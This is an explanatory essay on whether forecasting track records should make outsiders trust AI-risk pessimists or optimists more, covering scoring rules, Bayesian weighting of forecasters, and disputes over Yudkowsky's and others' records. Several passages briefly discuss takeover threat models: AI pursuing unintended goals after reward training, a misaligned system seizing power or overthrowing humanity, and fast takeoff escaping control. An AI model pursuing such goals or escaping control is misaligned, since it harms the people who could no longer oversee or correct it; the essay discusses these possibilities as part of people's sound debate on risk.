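# Do forecasting track records justify trusting AI pessimists or optimists more?

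## The question and the two camps

People who study artificial intelligence disagree about whether its advanced forms will cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. Many of them state their view as a probability, nicknamed p(doom) (short for "probability of doom") or, more plainly, a risk estimate. Published risk estimates range from zero to above 99 percent. The same people have also spent some twenty-five years predicting other things about AI, such as whether deep learning (training large neural networks on data, the method behind today's chatbots) would keep working, whether new abilities would arrive in sudden jumps, and how quickly AI would move from human level to far beyond it. Some of those predictions can now be checked. The question is whether the results give an outsider reason to trust one side's risk estimates more than the other's.

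Knowledgeable people can also be outsiders to this debate. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, agreed in 2026 to advise a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes the debate as layers of argument: the immediate objections, the standard replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. He admits that until recently his own objections came from the bottom layer, and that he knew many very intelligent people disagreed with him.

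Most people will never work through all the technical arguments about AI risk. They hear one well-informed expert call catastrophe nearly certain and another call it very unlikely, and they cannot tell from the arguments which of them is mistaken. Checking who was right in the past is a natural way to try to decide between them.

Doing so is a form of deference, which means moving one's own belief towards someone else's because of who holds it, as people do with doctors and engineers. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, thinks it reasonable for a newcomer to AI risk to defer to people who have spent years on the subject, though he sees hazards in it. When ten people defer to one, their agreement can look like ten independent opinions when it reflects only one. And people who choose to spend years on AI risk may well have found it alarming to begin with,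 so an average of their views could overstate the risk.

Deferring to the mainstream is also risky. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews recalls that in 2015 he dismissed worries about AI partly because computer scientists, financial institutions and insurers seemed unconcerned.

One way to choose whom to trust is by track record, meaning a person's or group's past predictions and how they turned out, rather than by fame, seniority or skill in argument. Some people with excellent records have no special knowledge of AI. Superforecasters, for example, are generalists whom researchers picked for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, where many people put probabilities on the same questions and the organisers score the answers. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked both superforecasters and specialists for risk estimates.

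Whom people trust affects how they spend money and time. A commenter under Garfinkel's post gives the example of work to prevent pandemics that could wipe out humanity. Such work matters in only one future out of 10,000 to someone who is 99.99 percent sure that AI will kill everyone, but it keeps more than half of its value to someone who puts the risk below 50 percent.

### Pessimists, capability sceptics and alignment optimists

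A pessimist is someone who gives a high probability to catastrophe from advanced AI. Pessimists usually expect AI to become very powerful, and the word does not imply that they expect slow progress. The best-known example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A 2025 New York Times profile, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, opens with Yudkowsky telling the reporter that there was "a 99.5 percent chance" of AI killing him. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has given a figure of 99.99 percent, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

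The reasoning behind such numbers is that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than all humans, and "we don't know how to do that safely", as Aaron Scher of MIRI puts it in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). The missing knowledge is about alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what people intend.

There is no agreed threshold for "high". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. That is much lower than Yampolskiy's figure but far higher than the risk people accept from aircraft or bridges, so it seems fair to count Hubinger among the pessimists. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, gives 10 to 20 percent, but he told CNN that anybody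 who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

On the other side, a capability sceptic thinks the risk is low because AI will not become very powerful soon. The psychologist Steven Pinker is a fairly clear case. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander quotes him as arguing that any intelligent system is a mechanism "good at solving some problems but not others", and that it can know about the world only what observation and experiment reveal. On this view, it is a mistake to extend a line of rising intelligence from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. In 2023, Pinker wrote of the AI of the day, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

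Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is harder to assign to a camp. He calls any risk estimate a wild guess, but told Axios that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Part of his case is scepticism about capabilities, as he has long doubted that today's language models lead to human-level intelligence. He has also argued that a superintelligent machine would have no inborn desire to preserve itself, which does not depend on how soon such a machine is built.

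Alignment optimists expect powerful AI but think people can probably keep it safe. In a 2023 essay, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of extinction from AI at 1 percent and called it "a tail risk worth considering". *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes the phrase and disputes some of their arguments. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, joined the optimists more recently. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of AI-caused extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming alignment research makes no further progress. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports the change but is less optimistic about alignment.

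Much of this optimism comes from the behaviour of existing models. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, the blogger agarriga asks why models should suddenly start thinking about taking over when they never have so far, even though the idea is in their training data. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* gives a reply most pessimists would accept, which is that people trust current models largely because those models could not seize power if they tried. Long training on reward, combined with a model's reflection on its own aims, might still produce a system that pursues goals nobody intended.

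Capability sceptics and alignment optimists both count as optimists because they give low risk estimates, but past AI progress tests their views differently. Suppose that in 2020 someone had asked Pinker, Yudkowsky and Belrose whether AI would pass the main professional examinations in law and medicine by 2026, and that each had answered in keeping with the views above. Pinker would have said no, and the other two yes. A pass would count against Pinker and equally in favour of the other two, and a fail would do the opposite. Neither result would help a reader choose between Yudkowsky and Belrose, who agree about how capable AI will become but disagree about what will happen then. A finding that "optimists" forecast badly could therefore be true of Pinker but irrelevant to Belrose's 1 percent risk estimate.

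Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who comments on AI, does not pair low risk with slow progress. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a debate published by Shapira, he expects AI to begin improving itself within a year but puts his p(doom) at "probably 0%", with 5 percent as the upper end. He argues that AI is a game with many players in which somebody has to pay for every data centre, so no single system can take control of the future. This reasoning has little to do with alignment technique.

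Narayanan also gives a 5 percent chance that by 2050 people will have discarded all human bodies for silicon ones, which he does not count as doom, though others might. Axios points out that some people use the word to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The estimates also cover different periods, with Hubinger's covering a decade and Narayanan's running to 2050. Comparing two people's numbers may therefore exaggerate their disagreement or hide the fact that they are worried about different events.

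### Three kinds of prediction

Capability predictions concern what AI will be able to do and when. In 2022 Alexander and Pinker took part in an argument over a sum that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had tried on two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. He asked how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another, and both models got it wrong. In 2022 people could only guess whether later models would do better, but anyone with a chatbot can now check. Many other capability predictions have settled answers. The most useful are resolved questions, where someone set rules in advance for deciding the answer, and the answer is now known.

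Other predictions concern how suddenly AI will advance, especially the speed of takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A fast takeoff might last days or weeks, and a slow one years or decades. The speed matters to risk because a slow takeoff gives people time to notice and correct a dangerous system, whereas a fast one might put the first such system beyond human control. Garfinkel observes that a very sudden takeoff was a central premise of the classic arguments for catastrophe. No one has yet observed a complete takeoff, so people have to examine whether progress so far has been smooth or has come in jumps, and then judge whether that pattern would hold at and above human level.

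Predictions of catastrophe itself are much harder to judge by track record. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a record of predicting one. If the catastrophe happens, nobody will be left to credit Hubinger for his forecast, while a safe decade would count only a little against him because he thought survival more likely.

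Many pessimists also make their predictions conditional. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explained to Persuasion that the title refers to anyone building artificial superintelligence. Nobody has built one, so humanity's survival to date neither refutes nor supports him. A review in Lawfare lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

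Researchers have begun to get evidence on some narrower questions about alignment. According to Transformer, LeCun and other leading researchers debated in 2019 whether people could ever get an AI to understand human values. Researchers can now put moral questions to a language model and study its answers. But a system may understand what people value without caring about it, and good behavior in a weak system may not persist in a stronger one, so pessimists and alignment optimists can look at the same well-behaved model without changing their forecasts.

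The questions that have been settled are mostly in an area where pessimists and alignment optimists tend to agree, and almost none are about what divides them. Anyone who uses a track record to adjust a risk estimate is therefore assuming that accuracy on one subject carries over to another.

### Four possible answers

One answer is to trust pessimists less. Garfinkel argues for a narrow version of this, based on some of Yudkowsky's older predictions. He thinks people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate of the risk from misaligned AI this century is in the low to mid single-digit percents. His argument is only about Yudkowsky, so extending it to pessimists in general would require evidence about the others.

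Matthews draws the opposite lesson, that people should trust them more. As a journalist in 2015, he wrote an article for Vox voicing the fear that speculation about AI was distracting a promising charitable movement. He now says he trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI and its dangers back then "much, much more". (He discloses that he works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research.) Matthews stresses that these people disagree a great deal about how dangerous AI is. In 2015 they were all open to the idea that AI might improve quickly and prove hugely important, and an alignment optimist could have been just as open to it.

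Alexander's letter to Pinker suggests a more limited change, which is to discount the capability sceptics. Alexander charges that since 2019 Pinker has found it implausible, at each new generation of models, that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. If capability sceptics as a group have forecast badly, a reader should give less weight to risk estimates that are low only because their holders expect progress to stall. This can raise the reader's own estimate considerably without showing whether pessimists or optimists are right about alignment. For example, a reader who gives equal weight to a pessimist at 90 percent, a capability sceptic at 1 percent and an alignment optimist at 1 percent gets an average of about 31 percent. Dropping the sceptic raises the average to about 46 percent.

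The remaining answer is that track records shouldn't change how much we trust either camp. Gold's point and Hinton's remark about wild guesses both point toward this answer. If nobody has a record of predicting catastrophes like this one, success with other questions may be irrelevant, and the reader has to go back to the arguments, as Gowers did. But good judgement might carry over from one subject to another. A forecaster who was careful and accurate about language models may be careful about extinction too, or may just have known a lot about language models.

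## How a forecasting record becomes a weight

Saying that one forecaster deserves more trust than another because of past results could mean slightly more trust or a hundred times more. The difference matters a great deal when one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 95 percent and another puts it at 5. We can calculate how much more trust is justified from their track records if we have a rule for scoring forecasts and enough questions to tell skill from luck.

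### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that an AI system will pass a certain exam this year. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A pass gives (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and a fail gives (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64, so lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In base 2, it is measured in bits, and a pass gives log₂ 0.8 = −0.32 bits while a fail gives log₂ 0.2 = −2.32 bits. Higher is better for the log score, and zero is perfect.

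Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe (Gneiting and Raftery 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Some sensible-looking rules aren't proper. If a contest awards points equal to the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, someone who believes an event is 70 percent likely can expect 0.58 points for saying 70 percent but 0.70 points for saying 100 percent, so the contest rewards exaggeration.

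Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, shows in one line why the Brier score does not. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is randomness that no forecaster can remove. The second is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster who correctly believes the probability is 70 percent can expect a score of 0.21 for reporting 70 percent, 0.25 for reporting 90 percent and 0.30 for reporting 100 percent.

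The expected log score is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). With natural logarithms, its slope as q changes is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p, zero when they are equal and negative when q is above p. Forecasters therefore again maximize their expected score by reporting p, the probability they actually believe.

Prizes can distort forecasts. The mathematics department at the University of York runs a forecasting contest for football World Cups, and MacKay (2025) explains in *Who has the best probabilities?* that a prize for first place alone gives players who are slightly behind a reason to overstate their confidence and hope for luck. Public reputation may create a similar incentive, because a bold prediction about AI that comes true probably earns its maker more attention than a long run of well-calibrated 65% forecasts.

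The Brier and log scores differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. If an event fails to happen, a forecaster who gave it 90 percent gets a Brier score of 0.81, and one who gave it 99.9 percent gets 0.998, which is only a little worse. Their log scores are −3.3 and −10 bits. A forecaster who gave it 100 percent gets a log score of minus infinity. When the York contest switched to log scores, some players finished with minus infinity because they made forecasts with complete certainty near the end.

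The psychologist Philip Tetlock led the tournaments that first identified superforecasters. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) recommend the log score for extreme risks because it heavily penalizes forecasters for giving a tiny probability to a disaster that then occurs.

### From scores to weights

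Consider a reader who cannot choose between two forecasters, A and B, and so treats each as a hypothesis about how the world works. The reader gives A's hypothesis a weight and B's a weight, with the two adding up to 1. This arrangement is a mixture of experts, and the reader's own forecast for any event is the weighted average

(weight of A × A's probability) + (weight of B × B's probability)

Now the event happens. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives A's new weight as the old weight times A's probability for the event, divided by the average above. B's new weight has the same divisor. Dividing one new weight by the other cancels it and leaves

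new weight of A ÷ new weight of B = (old weight of A ÷ old weight of B) × (A's probability ÷ B's probability)

The last bracket is the likelihood ratio. If the event does not happen, the same formula applies, using each forecaster's probability that it would not happen.

For example, suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gives an event an 80 percent chance while B gives it 40 percent. If the event happens, A ends up with twice B's weight, which is one bit of credit. If it doesn't happen, B ends up with three times A's weight, because B gave that outcome 60 percent and A gave it 20 percent. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is A's log score minus B's, so A's credit over a long record, in bits, is the difference between their total log scores. Three bits is a ratio of 8 to 1, and ten bits is about 1,000 to 1.

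The same rule applies to more than two forecasters. *Bayesian Ensembling* (2025) gives the general formula, which it calls Bayesian model averaging. Each model's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability it gave to the data.

The gambling version of this weighting is Kelly betting, which means staking the fraction of one's money that maximises the expected logarithm of the final sum. MacKay shows that a gambler who bets this way against a bookmaker multiplies their money by a factor whose logarithm is the difference between the two log scores. A forecaster's weight therefore changes as a Kelly bettor's bankroll would. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano relies on this equivalence in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which sets out what he and Yudkowsky staked on a mathematics competition.

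The derivation assumes that one of the forecasters is right, but both may be wrong. Suppose that events of some kind happen 70 percent of the time, and that A always says 60 percent and B always says 50. After enough questions, the rule gives nearly all the weight to A, even though A is also wrong. A large weight shows that a forecaster did better than the others, but that forecaster may still be poor.

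### What the weights do to a risk estimate

If a pessimist puts the risk of catastrophe at 95 percent and an optimist puts it at 5 percent, a reader who weights them equally will estimate 50 percent. If the pessimist has earned one bit of credit, the pessimist gets two-thirds of the weight and the estimate rises to (2 × 95 + 5) ÷ 3 = 65 percent. The same credit for the optimist would instead lower it to (95 + 2 × 5) ÷ 3 = 35 percent.

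| Ratio of weights | Bits of credit | Estimate if the pessimist leads | Estimate if the optimist leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 to 1 | 1 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 to 1 | 2.3 | 80% | 20% |
| 10 to 1 | 3.3 | 87% | 13% |
| 17 to 1 | 4.1 | 90% | 10% |

A ratio of 2 to 1 is a substantial difference in how much the reader trusts two people's judgement, but it still leaves the reader between 35 and 65 percent, and most people would probably want the same precautions at either figure. Moving outside the range of 20 to 80 percent takes a ratio of more than 5 to 1, and moving outside 10 to 90 percent takes more than 17 to 1.

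Averaging also makes it hard to reach a low estimate. If the optimist says 1 percent, as Pope and Belrose did, and the pessimist says 95, the reader needs to trust the optimist about 22 times as much to bring the combined estimate down to 5 percent. A modest advantage in track record therefore cannot justify ignoring the pessimist. It cannot justify adopting the pessimist's 95 percent either, because the average stays below that as long as the optimist gets any weight.

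### How slowly evidence accumulates

Earning a ratio of even 10 to 1 can take a long time. Suppose that events of a certain kind really do happen 70 percent of the time. One forecaster says 70 percent every time and another says 60. When the event happens, the first gains log₂(70/60) = 0.222 bits on the second, and when it doesn't, the first loses log₂(40/30) = 0.415 bits. The average gain per question is

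0.7 × 0.222 − 0.3 × 0.415 = 0.031 bits

At this rate, the better forecaster needs about 32 questions on average to gain one bit of credit, and about 107 to gain the 3.32 bits that correspond to odds of 10 to 1. Gains and losses on individual questions are large compared with the average gain. After 107 independent questions, a forecaster whose probabilities were all exactly right still has about a one in eight chance of being behind.

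The results are much the same with the Brier score. MacKay compares a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who is off by 10 points. In his example, the second forecaster has a 16 percent chance of scoring better over 100 questions and a 2 percent chance over 400. MacKay himself won York's 2010 World Cup contest, but his margin over 64 matches was so small that he concludes he probably got lucky.

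*Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) reports a similar result from another forecasting contest. Even in simulations that treated the contest winner's probabilities as the true ones, that forecaster came first only 28 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of coming first would have required about 576 matches.

A track record is weaker evidence of skill when the forecaster was picked out afterwards for having done well. Aldous simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with errors spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the best forecasters never won. The best forecasters gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same score, while a few of the many less accurate contestants happened to err in the direction of the actual outcomes. The effect weakened when Aldous made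 the whole field less accurate, and he calls his model over-simplified. But a great many people have made predictions about AI, and some would have impressive records even if they had all been guessing. A reader who adopts the risk estimate of whoever best predicted the past decade is therefore quite likely to be trusting someone who was lucky.

Big disagreements can be settled with far fewer questions. If the true probability is 70 percent and the second forecaster says 10 instead of 60, the first gains about 1.5 bits per question, and two or three questions are enough for odds of 10 to 1. When two forecasters give the same probabilities, as a pessimist and an alignment optimist often do about capabilities, the likelihood ratio is 1 however many questions they answer.

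### Questions that move together

The figure of 107 is correct only if the questions are independent, and questions about AI often aren't. Suppose ten benchmarks (standard tests of what AI systems can do) depend on a single advance in training, so that AI passes all ten if the advance comes and fails all ten otherwise. One forecaster gives AI a 70 percent chance of passing each benchmark, and the other gives it a 60 percent chance.

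If the advance comes, multiplying ten likelihood ratios of 70 to 60 gives odds of 4.7 to 1 in favor of the first forecaster. But only one question has been settled, whether the advance would come, so the correct ratio is 70 to 60, or about 1.2 to 1. The error is larger if the advance does not come. The same method then gives odds of almost 18 to 1 against the first forecaster, when the correct ratio is 4 to 3.

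Most cases are less extreme, but even moderate correlation makes a set of questions much less informative. If the results of every pair among n questions have the same correlation r, the set provides about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent questions. With a correlation of 0.3, the 107 questions are equivalent to about three independent ones. Adding more questions with the same correlation hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3.

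In principle, the log score can handle correlated predictions. A reader could score the probability the forecaster would have given each outcome after learning the earlier ones. After AI had passed nine benchmarks, both forecasters would presumably give it a nearly 100 percent chance of passing the tenth, so that result would barely change the weights. People who make predictions in essays and interviews seldom give these conditional probabilities, so a reader has to judge how many separate beliefs a record tested. Someone who expected deep learning to keep improving could have been right about translation, coding, mathematics and image generation because of that one belief.

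Forecasters' errors can be correlated too. Aldous notes that contestants who work from the same incomplete evidence will tend to err in the same direction, an effect his simulations leave out. When a whole camp gets a question wrong, that may amount to one shared mistake about the evidence.

### Whether accuracy lasts

All these calculations give a forecaster the same weight on every question, so they depend on skill carrying over from the scored questions to the unscored one.

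A reader who doubts that a track record carries over from one kind of question to another can include that doubt in the calculation. Suppose the pessimist has earned odds of 10 to 1 on capability questions, but the reader sees only a 20 percent chance that whatever produced this success also governs judgements about catastrophe, and otherwise weights the two sides equally. The pessimist's weight is then 0.2 × 10/11 + 0.8 × 1/2, or 58 percent, and the reader's risk estimate is 57 percent. If the reader were certain that the record carried over, the estimate would be 87 percent.

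A forecaster's record on AI capabilities may not carry over to forecasts of catastrophe, because both the subject and the time span are different. Most scored forecasts cover months or a few years, while many risk estimates cover decades. Researchers have studied the problem of longer time spans in fields other than AI.

Tetlock's first large project, *Expert Political Judgment*, collected specialists' forecasts about politics and economics, mostly for periods of one to five years. The specialists struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, and everyone was less accurate about more distant events. Tetlock later wrote that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", as quoted in Open Philanthropy's notes on the subject. Almost no ten-year forecasts had come due when he published, and Tetlock and colleagues say that the project had no data bearing directly on forecasts beyond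 five years. People nevertheless often cite it as proof that long-range forecasting is hopeless.

Superforecasters may lose accuracy more slowly than ordinary forecasters as questions look further ahead. In Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, most forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. Open Philanthropy's notes describe some longer ones, which the project judged by how often forecasters were on the correct side of 50 percent. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance, while superforecasters did about as well as they did at 125 days. But most risk estimates cover periods much longer than a year.

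For longer periods the historical record is surprisingly unhelpful. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evaluations of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned a new one, because his employer, Open Philanthropy, relied on such forecasts when making grants. He concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from any of them. Many of the old forecasts were too vague to mark. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard of reliability given. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so their calibration usually can't be judged. Someone whose predictions came true half the time was excellently calibrated if they had claimed 50 percent confidence, but terribly calibrated if they had claimed 90 percent.

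The 2024 study by Tetlock and colleagues fills a small part of this gap. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock had asked specialists and educated generalists which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked where borders would change or regions secede. By 2022 even the 25-year forecast periods had ended.

Specialists did clearly better than generalists on nuclear weapons questions, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057, and their advantage persisted over 25 years. On border questions, specialists scored 0.097 and generalists 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. Error also grew with time about two and a half times as fast on border questions as on nuclear ones. One explanation the researchers consider is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while there is no comparable science for predicting when a country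 will break up.

The evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Just three of the listed countries became declared nuclear powers, and those cases weren't fully independent, since Pakistan's tests in 1998 followed India's. Still, the study shows that long-range forecasting skill can exist, and that specialists can have it on one subject and lack it on a related one.

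The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war. As with AI catastrophe, forecasters have no track record on the event itself, so they have to be judged on smaller questions. Proliferation specialists put the chance of war in the first ten years at 5 percent, while the others put it at 13 percent, and the specialists scored better because no war came. For the next 50 years, the specialists gave 29 percent and the others 30, and for the next 100 years, 40 and 42. The specialists' better score justified giving them more weight, but this made almost no difference to the combined long-range estimate because the two groups' forecasts were nearly the same.

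Their lead was also fragile. When Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists fell behind the generalists, by more on the log score than on the Brier score. Each year without a disaster improves the record of everyone who called it unlikely, whether they judged the risk correctly or were just lucky.

Tetlock and colleagues expect arguments about long-range forecasting to go on indefinitely unless both sides commit in advance, and they suggest using likelihood ratios to do so. In their example, sceptics give a 10 percent chance that a jointly designed study will find a sizeable advantage for experts beyond 25 years, and their opponents give 50 percent. Finding that advantage would shift the weights by a factor of 5 against the sceptics, and not finding it would shift them by a factor of 1.8 in the sceptics' favour.

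## What a fair score requires

In the example from Tetlock and colleagues, both sides write down a probability before the study begins, so they know how far a result will shift the weights. People arguing about AI have rarely done this. Their predictions are mostly in essays, interviews and social media posts, often without a number or a date, and readers decide years later who was right.

### The pundit who always expects a recession

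Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, imagines a financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be coming but says nobody can predict when. Each time the market falls, the pundit claims to have predicted it. Markets fall every few years anyway, so the pundit will sometimes look right and never has to admit being wrong.

Jotto999, a pseudonymous forecaster, would give forecasters credit only if they register their forecasts before the event, word them clearly enough that people agree afterwards on whether it happened, attach probabilities, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck and cherry-picking. A pundit could do this by stating every January the chance that the economy would shrink for two consecutive quarters that year. After enough years, anyone could check whether recessions occurred in about 30 percent of the years when the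 pundit gave a 30 percent chance.

Jotto999's real target was Yudkowsky, who had been mocking the users of Metaculus, a website that scores people on the probabilities they give to future events. In April 2022 the users' combined forecast for a weak form of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do a wide range of the things people can do) moved about five years earlier. Yudkowsky publicly wondered what the forecast would look like in three more years. In May it moved by about as much again, after DeepMind released Gato, a single system that could hold a conversation and play video games. Yudkowsky said none of this news had changed his view. But he had indicated only that his median date was well before 2050, so nobody could tell whose forecast was better.

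Yudkowsky replied in the comments that his April remark had implied another large move within three years, and he claimed the move in May as a successful prediction. Eli Tyre answered that if the forecast had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would probably have forgotten the remark. A prediction that everybody would have made earns almost no credit, and another commenter, artifex, thought this one was too easy to deserve any, because most Metaculus users would also have expected a five-year drop at some point in three years. According to artifex, the forecast date went from June 2036 to July 2043 between July and September 2022 and later came back to March 2038, so predictions of a five-year drop and of a five-year rise would both have been right.

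### Is the standard too strict?

Several commenters thought Jotto999 had been unfair. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts when AGI will arrive, pointed out that Yudkowsky had never claimed a great forecasting record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo believed his own AGI forecasts were better than typical Metaculus forecasts, but he did not claim a better record because most questions about AGI would stay open for years. He thought it reasonable for outsiders to defer to Metaculus over Yudkowsky or himself. Outsiders deciding whom to trust have to rely on demonstrated accuracy, even though a forecaster who can't demonstrate it may be right.

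Rob Bensinger of MIRI shared and endorsed a list of points by Elizabeth van Nostrand. She argued that precise forecasting works for only a small subset of problems, and often not for the most important ones. An investor may correctly believe that a share is overpriced without knowing when its price will fall, and so can't make a good dated forecast. She also accepted that precise forecasts are much harder to fake, and that people shouldn't make vague predictions and then take credit whatever happens. Bensinger himself treated Yudkowsky's remarks as weak evidence and changed his mind a little.

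In a later exchange Bensinger complained that Jotto999 was applying the standard unevenly. Jotto999 had objected that remarks without probabilities were not a track record when Yudkowsky claimed some successes, but had shared Garfinkel's criticism of Yudkowsky on Twitter even though it was based on similar remarks. Jotto999 replied that Garfinkel's examples weren't a track record either, but that if someone suggests they have been anticipating events well, other people may point out where they seem to have been wrong, even if nobody can score it. This is a reasonable defence of Garfinkel, since a few bad misses can show that a boast is unfounded. But they can't show that the person forecasts worse than others, because nobody has searched the others' old writings in the same way.

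The narrow definition, which counts only scored forecasts, also leaves most pessimists and optimists with no record to compare. David Manheim, who later reviewed Jotto999's post, agreed with its main point but thought it focused far too much on Yudkowsky, since few people in that community have significant forecasting records. A reader who wants more evidence has to accept looser predictions, which are easy to misjudge.

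### Marking old predictions

Hardly anyone keeps a complete list of their predictions. Under Jotto999's post, commenters tried to assemble one for Yudkowsky from memory and old web pages. Peter McCluskey recalled that Yudkowsky had bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the market reached its low for the year. The user niplav found a registry of bets that showed two losses for Yudkowsky and no wins. Either comment alone would give a misleading impression of his record. Garfinkel also chose his examples deliberately. Without a full list, nobody can calculate a success rate, and a writer who gets only 10 percent of 200 predictions right can still cite 20 successes.

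A vaguely worded prediction is hard to score even when it was plainly a good one. Donald Hobson gave the example of someone in 1970 who predicts more technical progress in computers than in rockets. This person is clearly right in some sense, but it is hard to write a rule that captures that sense and has no loopholes. Jotto999 suggested using a basket of questions, such as computing's share of the economy compared with that of rockets, or how many people own a computer compared with how many have flown in a rocket. If most of the answers agreed, no single loophole would matter much.

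Predictions about AGI are particularly hard to score. Christiano expected disputes over whether AGI had arrived to leave the date uncertain by a few years at best, and said he could easily imagine someone arguing that it already existed in 2022. Hobson quoted a proposed rule that required an AI to "reliably" pass a two-hour test in which judges try to tell it from a human, but then counted a single demonstration as enough.

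A precise rule can also measure something other than what readers care about. David Johnston, one of the Metaculus forecasters, explained that the question required a single system that handled both language and games. He had doubted that anyone would bother to build that combination, even once it was possible. Gato removed that doubt, and he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. So part of the change that Yudkowsky mocked may have reflected the wording of the question rather than a new opinion about how fast AI was improving.

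Hindsight makes it easy to fit old views to new facts. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI would suddenly surpass human abilities, and Yudkowsky later said he had come off better. Zack M. Davis supported him with an example. Hanson had predicted that AI would be able to use CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing, and language models showed the opposite. But Davis added that such comparisons are not a forecasting record, because people can explain why events fit their worldview almost as easily as they can defend the worldview itself.

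Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum where the post appeared, then demonstrated the problem. Christiano counted it against Yudkowsky that AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts, which made it less plausible that a handful of people could take over the world with AI. Habryka replied that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 for GPT-3, and that teams of ten could still push the field forward. Christiano said the exchange mostly confirmed that people should make actual predictions, and Habryka agreed. Ten months later Davis counted 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against him and said he had moved away from his earlier view, but noted that he had also expected huge teams to keep contributing. Nobody can say how much credit he should lose, but it would be easy to calculate if he had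 given, say, a 30 percent chance that OpenAI's next major model would list more than 200 contributors.

Forecasters also revise their views before the deadline, so the scorer has to decide which forecasts count. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20 percent chance in January, 50 percent from June and 90 percent from November, and the event happens at the end of December. The Brier score is 0.64 for the first forecast and 0.01 for the last. The average over the twelve months, weighted by how long each forecast stood, is 0.37. Someone who joined in November and said 90 percent would score 0.01 despite having made no earlier forecast.

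Jotto999, who had made predictions on 1,114 Metaculus questions and never updated most of them, suggested comparing each forecaster's log score with that of the Metaculus community's forecast on the same question at the time the forecaster predicted. Forecasters who predict late would then gain nothing from information that everyone has.

### How graders turned 86 percent into 7

Graders can disagree widely even when the list of predictions is fixed. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects very fast technical progress, claimed that 127 of his 147 predictions about 2009 were correct, or 86 percent. Luu (2026), in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, puts the figure at 7 percent, a result he first reached in 2022.

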